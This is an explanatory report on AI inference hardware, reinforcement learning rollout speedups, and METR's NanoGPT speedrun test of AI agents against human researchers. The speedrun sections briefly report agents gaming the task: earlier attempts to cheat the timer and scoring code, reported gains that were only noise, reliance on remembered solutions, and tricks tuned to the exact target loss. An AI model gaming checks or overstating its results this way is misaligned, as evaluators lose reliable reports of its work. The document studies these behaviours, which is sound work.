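OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia chips, but they did not run the full set of tests. Every request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Agents work over many turns with much longer texts, and SemiAnalysis had not seen results from its own test of agent work.

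Comparing the chips by work per watt also favours Jalapeño, which is rated at 700 watts against the GB300's 1,400. Based on OpenAI's figures, one GB300 at peak produces about 20% more tokens than one Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20 to 25%. Work per watt is still a reasonable measure for OpenAI, because electricity limits how many chips its data centres can run.

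The headline results also exclude speculative decoding for both chips, although Nvidia's customers commonly use it. When OpenAI allowed it for the GB300 alone, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in work per watt, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in response time. Jalapeño should also improve with speculative decoding.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin is a fairer comparison, since it also uses the latest generation of HBM and was already reaching customers in August. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the best Vera Rubin results then public and found that it produced more tokens for the same power and about as many per dollar. Both systems had immature software, so the ranking could easily change. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, told Tom's Hardware that internal comparisons with Vera Rubin looked good (*OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s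 internal use*, 2026), but OpenAI has not published them.

Jalapeño will have little effect on OpenAI's total computing for a while. The company planned to start using it by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually through 2027, with most of the output late in the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others because Jalapeño isn't designed for training. Jalapeño could still free up GPUs for training by taking over work for customers.

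### How AI helped design the chip

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone "from design to production in nine months". Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives that figure and another of under 20 months. Both can be right because they cover periods with different start and end points.

Chip engineers describe what a circuit should do in code, at the register-transfer level (RTL), then turn the code into a physical layout. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to the factory. The nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out, so "production" in the announcement means only that the design was ready to manufacture. The longer count runs from the initial architecture to the first working chip. Shan and colleagues give a third figure, about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out.

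| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts building the team |
| Late 2024 | First concept of the architecture |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips arrive from the factory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results |
| 2027 | Volume production |

Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. The part that took nine months would therefore usually take about 18.

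AI models helped most with work that engineers can write as code and check quickly. The team used XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google and turns code much like ordinary software into circuit descriptions. Engineers could ask a model to write or change part of the design, then simulate the result. This let them make major changes up to the day they froze the circuit description, known as the RTL. AI also improved some arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says this made the matrix units 10% smaller and the vector units, which handle simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers, 8% smaller. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was using the same approach to improve AMD hardware.

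The models later wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. According to OpenAI's Hot Chips slides, as recorded by ServeTheHome, AI-written kernels for selected blocks of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing versions by human experts. If those blocks took half of the running time and became 1.6 times faster, the whole model would run only 1.23 times faster.

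According to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae, AI took about 40 hours to raise the speed of one attention program from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94%. The first version was probably meant only to give correct answers, so the final speed is more informative than the size of the improvement. The short time is also impressive, because programming a new chip well is usually slow. OpenAI got three openly available models, one of them its own, running well on Jalapeño within two months, although none had been in the chip's original production plan.

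AI did not noticeably shorten manufacturing. The first chips arrived about six months after tape-out, and volume production comes more than a year after tape-out. The whole project will have taken about 40 months, from mid-2024 to late 2027. If AI saved nine months of design, the project would otherwise have taken about 49 months, so AI would have shortened it by less than a fifth.

AI may not fully account for the nine months, either. OpenAI's June announcement also mentions Broadcom's chip implementation experience and close cooperation between the hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues also point to heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very good team. No similar team designed the same chip without AI, so the size of AI's contribution is unknown.

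Even so, shorter design times would weaken one cause of architectural lock-in. When researchers adopt a different kind of model, a company could design a chip for it sooner, though it would still have to wait for the chip to be manufactured.

### Why inference has become cheaper

Cheaper inference lets a laboratory run more agents and tests on the same budget, but better chips explain only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looked separately at open-weight models, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. It attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

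If compute per dollar grows at its long-run rate of 1.5 times a year, hardware would account for about a quarter of a fivefold fall in price in a year, and less than a fifth of a tenfold one. These shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. They are rough estimates, since prices for AI chips may not follow the long-run trend.

Jalapeño's gain of 1.5 to 1.9 times in performance per watt is useful, but Shan and colleagues say speculative decoding alone makes each token three to five times cheaper, and it also works on GPUs. Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom a lower profit margin than it would pay Nvidia, rather than from technical progress.

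A chip built to run a single model could be an exception. Financial Express reports that Taalas claims a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, against 20 to 49 cents on GPUs. Those prices imply a saving of 27 to 65 times, although the same article calls it tenfold. Either saving would exceed several years of normal hardware progress, but only for a small model that is no longer close to the best.

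### Whether faster inference speeds up research

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says its research teams use Ultrafast to search for information, query data and combine the results. It says work that they might have left to run overnight can now go through several rounds in a day.

This is plausible for some kinds of work. Suppose an agent needs eight hours to search experiment logs, test explanations and write up what it finds. With the 5.6-fold speedup that Cerebras measured on professional tasks, it would finish in under an hour and a half. A researcher could correct its approach and try again several times before the evening. But Ultrafast won't shorten an overnight training run on GPUs.

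Fast chips also offer only a partial advantage in testing a model. Er reports that Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The gap reflects differences between the two models as well as the effect of the chip. A laboratory could also get its results sooner by spreading the questions over a larger number of ordinary chips, since no answer depends on another. Fast chips have a clearer advantage when an agent needs the result of one step before it can take the next, as in tracking down an error.

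There appears to be no published measurement of whether faster inference raises research output. The available evidence is speed tests and statements from companies that sell the service. In Er's post, an OpenAI researcher says tasks now finish before he can switch to something else, which makes him much more productive. That may well be true, but people can feel more productive without discovering more. A better test would give research teams the fast mode in randomly chosen weeks and count how many experiments they finished and how many of the resulting improvements other people could replicate.

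## Reinforcement learning runs that wait for the model to write

A faster inference chip can shorten a reinforcement learning run, because the model has to write the answers it will learn from. Laboratories use reinforcement learning after the basic training on text, mainly to improve reasoning and coding. A researcher comparing two ways of scoring answers has to wait for the model to write the answers, so the length of the experiment depends partly on inference speed.

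### One step of training

Each step of a run has four parts:

1. The model receives a batch of problems and writes several answers to each. An answer, together with any tool use along the way, is called a rollout.
2. A program or another model scores each rollout. Code might earn 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
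4. The system copies the new weights to the chips that generate text, and the next step begins.

Most openly available models learn through some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model usually writes 8 or 16 answers to each problem. The method compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers get a value of +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

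Writing the answers takes most of the time in these runs. Qin, He and colleagues (2026) measured this on three models in *Seer*, then tested their own software, also called Seer, which speeds up the writing. Many of the researchers work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. They ran everything on Nvidia H800 GPUs and compared Seer with veRL, a widely used open-source system.

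| | Moonlight | Qwen2-VL-72B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths | Reasoning about text and images | Maths |
| GPUs | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Answers per step | 3,200 | 9,600 | 6,400 |
| Average answer, in tokens | 22,386 | 7,615 | 38,959 |
| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | 65,536 | 40,960 | 98,304 |
| Share of time: rollouts | 84% | 63% | 87% |
| Share of time: training | 14% | 31% | 10% |
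| Share of time: loading new weights | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Rollout time per step, veRL | 65 minutes | 66 minutes | 203 minutes |
| Rollout time per step, Seer | 36 minutes | 32 minutes | 138 minutes |

Rollouts took about 80% of the time on average. Kimi K2 wrote roughly 250 million tokens for a single update to its weights.

Other measurements are somewhat lower. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that rollouts took 66% to 72% of the time in each step for a model with 14 billion weights and much shorter answers. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share above 90%, but takes that figure from an earlier paper.

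### The long tail

Some answers are far longer than the rest. In tests by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000. At 50 tokens a second for each answer, a 1,000-token answer would take 20 seconds and a 16,000-token answer more than five minutes. If training can't start until every answer is complete, most of the chips sit idle for most of that time. Adding chips barely helps, because each token in the long answer depends on the ones before it.

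Qin and colleagues measured this tail as the time a system spends on only the last 10% of answers. With veRL, it took about half of the rollout time for Moonlight and Qwen2-VL-72B, and a quarter for Kimi K2.

Memory limits and scheduling also slowed the rollouts. The key-value cache grows with each answer, and when it fills a GPU's memory, the system has to set some answers aside and recompute their cache later. This happened 13,686 times in one step of the Qwen2-VL-72B run. The last 5% of answers to finish had started, on average, 42% of the way through the rollouts, so many long answers finished late partly because they had started late. Each group of GPUs was also idle for an average of 37% of the time because the work was unevenly divided.

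Seer reduces these delays in three ways. It cuts answers into pieces and keeps their caches in a shared store, so any group of GPUs with free memory can continue an answer. It also writes one answer to each problem early to estimate how long the others will be, then starts the problems with the longest estimates first. Lastly, it uses speculative decoding, predicting upcoming tokens from other answers to the same problem.

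On Qwen2-VL-72B, the first change raised throughput by a factor of 1.42. Adding the second brought this to 1.56, and adding the third brought it to 2.04. Knowing every answer's length in advance would have raised the 1.56 only to 1.63. Across the three models, Seer increased rollout throughput by a factor of 1.44 to 2.04 and cut tail latency by 72% to 94%.

RollPacker instead groups the long answers into separate steps. In most steps, it starts 25% more problems than it needs, and 25% more answers to each, then keeps the first to finish. Problems that take too long go into a queue. Once the queue is full, the system runs a step for them in which every answer can reach its full length. This grouping alone made training on code 1.48 times faster. The full system also overlaps scoring and some of the training with the rollouts. Gao and colleagues report that whole runs were 2.03 to 2.56 times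 faster than with veRL.

They say that grouping long answers changes only the order of the training material, but it seems to change the content too. If the system starts ten answers to a problem and keeps the first eight to finish, it drops the two slowest, which are usually the longest. Training would then include too few long answers to problems completed in the ordinary steps. In their tests, accuracy followed nearly the same curve as in ordinary training, so the effect may be small.

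### How speculative decoding shortens the tail

Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks several guessed tokens in one pass, works best in the tail, when a GPU has only a few answers left to generate. Its arithmetic circuits are then mostly idle, so checking extra tokens adds almost no time. With hundreds of answers in progress, the circuits are already busy, and checking wrong guesses takes up capacity the other answers could use.

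The method must not change what the model is likely to write, or the researcher would be running a different experiment. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model accepts guessed tokens up to the first mismatch. At each position, the model calculates its usual probabilities for the next token and draws one at random from them. If the drawn token matches the guess, the check of the next position is also valid, because it assumed the right preceding text. At the first mismatch, the system keeps the model's own token and discards the remaining guesses. Every token in the answer therefore comes from the model's own probabilities, so bad guesses slow the method down without changing which answers are likely.

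If each guess has the same chance α of being right and the system guesses γ tokens at a time, one pass produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.6, three guesses give about 2.2 tokens per pass and eight give only about 2.5, because a wrong guess makes all the later ones useless.

The system also has to keep its guesses accurate while training changes the model. Shao, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Beat the long tail*, do this by taking guesses from the model's own recent answers. For each problem, their software stores those answers in a suffix tree, an index that quickly finds where a sequence of tokens has occurred before. The software finds the longest match for the end of the current answer and proposes the tokens that followed it. Older answers become less useful as the model changes, so the software keeps only recent ones.

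Distribution-aware speculative decoding is named for the way it takes the spread of answer lengths into account. Shao and colleagues estimate the time for one pass as a fixed amount plus a small amount for each token checked. If the longest answer in a batch needs 16,000 passes and the others need 1,000, guessing tokens for the short answers adds work without ending the batch any sooner. Generating two tokens per pass on the long answer would halve the passes for the whole batch. The software therefore predicts from past attempts which answers will be long, and guesses more tokens for those and none for the short ones. It revises the prediction as an answer grows.

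The method cut rollout time by about half in a maths run on eight H100 GPUs and by about a quarter in a code run on 16 GPUs. In both runs, average scores rose at about the same rate as in ordinary training, as expected if the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The runs were small, with models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and the maths run lasted only 30 steps.

Copying guesses from earlier answers depends on the model seeing the same problems again. Qin and colleagues object that leading laboratories mostly use new problems in each step, so there are no earlier answers to copy from. Seer instead uses the other answers that the model is currently writing to the same problem. In a simulation on 20 problems, guesses based only on an answer's own text gave 1.70 tokens per pass, and adding 15 other answers raised this to 2.53.

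### How much faster the whole run becomes

Amdahl's law limits what faster writing can achieve. If rollouts take 80% of a step and consist entirely of generation, making generation ten times faster gives

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6,

and no inference chip can make the step more than five times faster. The limit depends heavily on the share. It is about 2.7 times for Qwen2-VL-72B and 7.7 times for Kimi K2.

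Chang and colleagues timed both generation and the whole training step. With one common training method, their software made generation slightly more than twice as fast, cutting it from 31.5 to 15.2 seconds. The whole step became 1.5 times as fast, falling from 47.5 to 31.5 seconds, because the other 16 seconds hardly changed.

The same correction applies to Seer, whose gain of up to 2.04 times covers only the rollouts. Given the time shares above, its gains would make a whole step 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. A 100-step run of Moonlight would take about 3.4 days, down from 5.4. A team that needs each result before choosing its next experiment could finish eight such runs a month instead of five. RollPacker's larger figure already covers the whole run, so it isn't directly comparable with Seer's 2.04.

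A faster run doesn't improve the final model by the same factor. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that performance rises with the logarithm of training time. On that pattern, each doubling of training adds about the same improvement. Doubling the speed would let researchers fit one more doubling of training into the same time, or try twice as many variations with the original amount of training.

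### What a faster chip leaves unchanged

The calculation above counts only the time spent writing, but an agent also uses tools during a rollout. It might edit a file, start a program and wait for the output before writing the next token. If a rollout takes 20 minutes of writing and 10 minutes of running programs, even instant writing would make it only three times faster.

Chen and colleagues trained several large models on programming tasks, in which each rollout needs at least one sandbox, an isolated computer environment for running the model's code. In one run, the number of tool calls per task grew from about 20 to 51. In another, they tried 960 rollouts at once, and some sandboxes took an hour to start because of a resource limit on their account, which the provider later raised. In the two runs for which they describe how rollout time was divided, the model's writing still took most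 of it, so faster inference would have helped.

Scoring time depends on the task. Gao and colleagues found that scoring took 5% of each step for maths, where a program compares the answer with the known one, and 13% for code, where test suites have to run. It took 7% when another language model judged the answers, and a faster inference chip could speed up that kind of scoring too. Once RollPacker had shortened the rollouts, scoring took a larger share of the remaining time, so its developers had it score each answer as soon as it was ready, while the model was still writing others.

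Scoring an answer with a physical simulation can take much longer than checking maths, and people may need hours or days to judge a long piece of work. If a chemist has to make a molecule to score an answer, inference speed hardly matters. This is a serious limit for general intelligence, because many useful skills have no quick automatic test. Loading new weights takes only 2% to 6% of the time in the Seer measurements, but that share would also grow if everything else became faster.

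Faster writing can also produce answers that are useless for training. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, a large openly available model, it solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The training method, GRPO, cannot improve the model using such problems, and the training GPUs spent 74% of the time waiting for useful answers. Harder problems could have reduced that wait without any new chips.

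### Learning from an older version of the model

Asynchronous training also reduces waiting, because some chips keep writing while others train on the answers already available. Each step then takes about as long as the slower activity, whereas a synchronous step takes as long as both combined. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, the training GPUs could use 2.75 answers a second, but three times as many writing GPUs supplied only 1.95. Writing about 1.4 times faster would have closed the gap. Speeding up writing further would have helped only if the team had moved some GPUs from writing to training.

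The drawback is that the model may have changed by the time it is trained on an answer. Suppose an old version often made an algebra mistake that the current version no longer makes. Training on the old answers would keep correcting that mistake and do little to correct the current version's mistakes. Developers therefore limit how old an answer can be. Chen and colleagues allowed answers to be up to 16 updates old in two of their runs.

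APRIL, the system by Zhou and colleagues, does this on a smaller scale. It requests 512 answers, stops when 256 are complete and saves the unfinished ones for the next step, when a newer version of the model continues them. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from an earlier version. Rollout throughput rose by 24% to 44% with GRPO, but by only 8% to 11% with a related method. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was about the same as in ordinary training, and sometimes 7 to 8 points higher.

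Qin and colleagues got a worse result when they tried the same idea on Moonlight. After about 50 steps, the model's scores fell behind those from synchronous training and stayed behind. The team thinks this happened because stopping early leaves too few long answers in each batch. Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 16,384 tokens, a quarter of the usual limit for Moonlight, which may explain some of the difference. Both teams were also testing their own system against an alternative.

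When an agent resumes a programming task after a weight update, it finds files that the older version left half edited. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in one of their runs.

Chen and colleagues say synchronous training wastes too much computing to be practical at large scale, but Qin and colleagues say many practitioners still prefer it because it is more stable and easier to reproduce. Faster writing makes the choice less important because it shortens the wait that asynchronous training is meant to avoid. In a comparison on Qwen2-VL-72B, Seer's synchronous rollouts had 43% higher throughput than the method that carries over unfinished answers.

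### Software gains and inference chips

The gains from Seer, RollPacker, APRIL and distribution-aware speculative decoding all came from software, since each team ran the old and new systems on the same kind of GPU. *Taming the Long-Tail*, a paper with co-authors at Nvidia, reports that software also made whole runs more than 1.7 times faster, by training a small guessing model on GPUs that the tail had left idle. Compute per dollar has improved 1.5 times a year over the long run, and at that rate it would take about two years to match RollPacker's improvement in training time.

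Better software also leaves less for a new chip to improve. With Seer's speedup, rollouts would take about 45% of a Qwen2-VL-72B training step. A chip that generated text instantly would then make the step at most 1.8 times faster, compared with 2.7 times without Seer.

A rollout also needs high throughput at the start, when the model is writing thousands of answers, and low latency at the end, when only a few are unfinished. Chips that keep weights in fast on-chip memory would suit the last few answers, but the system would have to move the caches to them and load new weights after each update. The Taalas chip can't do this job because its weights are part of the circuit, and reinforcement learning changes the weights at every step.

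Two large companies presented inference chips for this purpose in 2026. In its *Maia 200* announcement, Microsoft says its Superintelligence team will use the chip for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that some of the team's internal projects were already running on the chip, but did not say whether they included reinforcement learning.

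Google has split its latest TPU into two chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t for pre-training and the TPU 8i for generating text, including during the later stages of training. The 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as the 8t and about 1.3 times the bandwidth to its main memory. In August, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed both as "coming soon".

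Neither company appears to have published a measured speedup for a reinforcement learning run. Google claims that the 8i gives up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than its predecessor. If a laboratory spent the same amount and its model wrote 1.8 times faster, a training step that spends 80% of its time on rollouts would become about 1.55 times faster. Seer's software would give about the same speedup on GPUs that laboratories already have.

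## The NanoGPT speedrun, where experiments take minutes

In the runs that Qin and colleagues measured, generating the answers for a single reinforcement learning step took an hour or more. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun now train a whole language model in under two minutes because the model is tiny. The contest therefore gives an idea of how research proceeds when experiments are quick and cheap, and of how useful the results are for larger models.

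### The contest

Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started the speedrun in May 2024. The task is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on:

loss = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. That is roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. Contestants can change the network's design, the training method and the low-level code. Jordan, in *modded-nanogpt*, keeps a public history of the records, so each contestant can start from the best code so far.

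Training time fell from 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds by record 78, in March 2026. The chips stayed the same, so the whole speedup of more than 31 times came from better methods and software. At that speed, one server can do about 40 runs an hour, whereas training AlexNet once took five to six days.

The record has since fallen much further. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) lists a time of 39.9 seconds and describes Brunborg's own run of 6.7 seconds, which relies on a large lookup table.

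Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from earlier work sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted from it by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

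### Muon and two other improvements

That one early invention was Muon, at record 3. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix, which is itself a matrix M. Any such matrix can be written as

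M = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V describe a set of directions and S holds the size of the change in each one. A few directions often dominate, so the others hardly change. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same size.

Calculating U, S and V exactly is slow on a GPU. Muon instead uses a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, the computer scales M down to get a starting matrix X and then repeats

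X ← 1.5 X − 0.5 X Xᵀ X.

Each round turns a size s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A size of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Muon uses a longer formula that raises small sizes faster. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large language models from China, were later trained with Muon.

For record 12, the contestant switched to FlexAttention, a new feature of the PyTorch software library that efficiently limits which tokens the model compares with each other. METR credits the switch with a 30% speedup, although it took little original research.

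A later invention, the bigram hash embedding, cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. The model looks up a learned list of numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens and adds it to every layer's calculation. This gives the model direct information about what usually follows a common pair. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a hash function assigns them to a smaller table in which some pairs share an entry.

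Most gains were smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that saved roughly half a second to four seconds each.

### What a 1% gain costs people

In July, METR used the contest to compare AI agents with human researchers. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The person does better only when the budget is larger. The measure only works if the agent stops finding improvements sooner than the person, as agents did in earlier tests of this kind.

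METR first estimated the cost of human labour. Two prolific contestants said that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 142 hours, or 14 to 15 hours for each 1%. A language model that read the code of every record estimated 10 hours, but its estimates tended to be lower than the contestants'. After correcting for this, METR settled on about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

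The true figure could easily be twice as high. One of the two contestants also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds almost 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average the pair reported. The estimate also leaves out the work behind the published papers they used.

The cost of a 1% gain stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

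Both contestants said they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. They tried many ideas on a single GPU and spent most of their time on ones that failed. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. That is probably because the runs are so small and cheap that lowering their cost further doesn't help much.

### The six agent runs

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78. Each had four servers with eight H100s apiece and up to $10,000 for tokens and GPU time over five days. The timer and scoring code were off limits because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

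The late starting point was meant to stop the models from remembering the answers. In an earlier trial that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and then used ideas from later records. When METR asked the models about records after 78, none of them knew any.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. They had found only noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best did as follows:

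| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after repeated tests | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the speedup worth keeping, according to the contest's maintainer | About 60% | About 50% |
| Horizon if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if it costs $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if it costs $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

By METR's estimate of the human cost, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%, well above what either agent achieved. But the horizon depends heavily on that estimate, as the last three rows show. METR's comparison also covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

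Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, which uses long texts. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that feeds text to the GPUs, and the maintainer called this the "coolest" of the changes. But the agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The maintainer thought many of these adjustments would be less useful for other models than typical human contributions are.

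Newer models would probably do better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. In about 10,000 runs over two weeks, an agent using Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The company's two agents relied heavily on methods that people had just published, and neither improved on the baseline when the company required every idea to be new.

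By August people had cut the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models that tried to match that record from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5 worked for almost nine days and GPT-5.5 for one, so it is fairer to compare them after 24 hours, when Fable 5 had closed 41%, Opus 4.8 16% and GPT-5.5 8%.

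### Most of the bill was for experiments

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. The rest was for the tokens the models read and wrote. If experiments account for $8,000 of a $10,000 run, making tokens ten times cheaper would reduce the total to $8,200, and making them free would reduce it to $8,000.

METR thinks this split reflects a wasteful harness, the software that gave the agents their tools and managed their experiments. The agents had all 32 GPUs available the whole time and ran many experiments they probably didn't need. With a quarter as many experiments, the same run would have cost $2,000 for experiments and $2,000 for tokens, and cheaper tokens would have mattered more. The split at large laboratories could be different, since testing a method on a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

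A cheaper run would not have raised the horizons much. If an agent stops improving at 1.5%, its horizon cannot exceed $3,750, because people can achieve the same gain for that amount of money. The agent would need better ideas, or at least more of them, to reach a longer horizon.

More hardware sped up the work. In METR's earlier trials, agents had one server and spent more time waiting for training runs, which faster inference would not have shortened. With four servers, the agents ran experiments in parallel and used tokens about twice as fast, and their experiments seemed slightly more ambitious.

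### Whether small gains carry over to large models

Eight H100s running at their rated 16-bit peak can perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 85.56 seconds. Training Llama 3 8B took about a million times as many. A method that helps in the speedrun may do nothing at that scale, and one that looks useless there may become important.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tests how the benefit of a method changes with scale. According to Epoch AI, it compares how much compute a modern transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, need to reach the same loss. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times.

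Most of that gain came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. The benefit of both changes grows with scale. The other methods examined contributed little, and their benefit did not seem to grow.

If that is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress depends on having more compute. A laboratory might discover the transformer through small experiments, but it would see only a fraction of the benefit until it trained a much larger model. A search that keeps any change that saves a second in a tiny run could also favour the wrong methods for large models.

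There is little evidence for such large gains, though. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, close to the scale of the speedrun, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. The paper also does not account for better training data.

Muon shows that a discovery from the speedrun can carry over to much larger models. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the researcher Andrej Karpathy says many recent improvements to nanochat, his small training project, also came from the speedrun code. He could spend about $73 to train a model that beat the original GPT-2 on a set of tests, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. But nanochat is close to the speedrun in size, so it is weaker evidence than Muon that discoveries carry over to larger models. A reader commenting on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was more sceptical and compared the contest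 to hobbyists finding better ways to grow a common bacterium.

### How poorly researchers can measure software progress

The speedrun is unusual because everyone works towards the same target on the same hardware. Elsewhere, researchers have to estimate progress from published models, often without knowing how much compute each one used. Epoch AI collected estimates of how many times less compute a given ability needs each year, and their margins of error ran from 1.1 to 300.

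One common method is to pick a test score and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. With only a few models for each score, the result can be absurd, such as a 30,000-fold reduction per year. Another method fits a formula to many models at once, but this usually requires assumptions that are clearly wrong, such as that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's article, one of its own estimates could be nine times too high for this reason.

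His best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use is near the bottom of that range. He also suspects that much of the progress came from better data, including text generated by other models, which would make the usual term "algorithmic progress" misleading.

Even for the speedrun, the estimated rate of progress depends on the measure used. METR cites two analyses of progress since the original GPT-2. One found that training had become 707 times faster on fixed hardware, and the other that it had become about 75 times cheaper. Measured only by the number of operations needed, both found an improvement of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

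### How quick feedback can mislead

Two runs of the same code rarely give exactly the same result, because the starting weights are random and one server may be slightly faster than another. For one recent record, the best official time was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant measured 86.74 seconds for the same code. The improved version took 86.22 seconds, which was slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the contestant's own run of the old code. The maintainer therefore subtracted 0.52 seconds from the old record.

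The more changes an agent tests, the more will look good by luck. If it tries 650 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking good, about 32 will seem to work. An agent that keeps the best result each time will report steady progress without having improved anything, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did.

Repeating the promising runs and averaging the results reduces the random error. Averaging n runs reduces it by a factor of √n, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. METR ran each promising solution at least 40 times. At 85.56 seconds a run, 40 runs take 57 minutes on one server, so reliably testing for a very small gain can take about an hour even in this contest. Faster training chips, or more of them, would shorten that time.

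Agents can also make mistakes by giving up on a method too soon. The loss often drops noticeably towards the end of a training run, when the changes to the weights usually get smaller. Prime Intellect found that one of its agents sometimes stopped runs before that point, which could make a good method look bad. The agents also rejected some new optimizers without first adjusting basic settings to suit them.

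Even an accurate result can be misleading if the target differs from the real goal. In METR's test, one agent stopped training the first time the loss reached 3.28, and another froze part of the network just before the target. The maintainer rejected both tricks because they depended too closely on the exact target loss.

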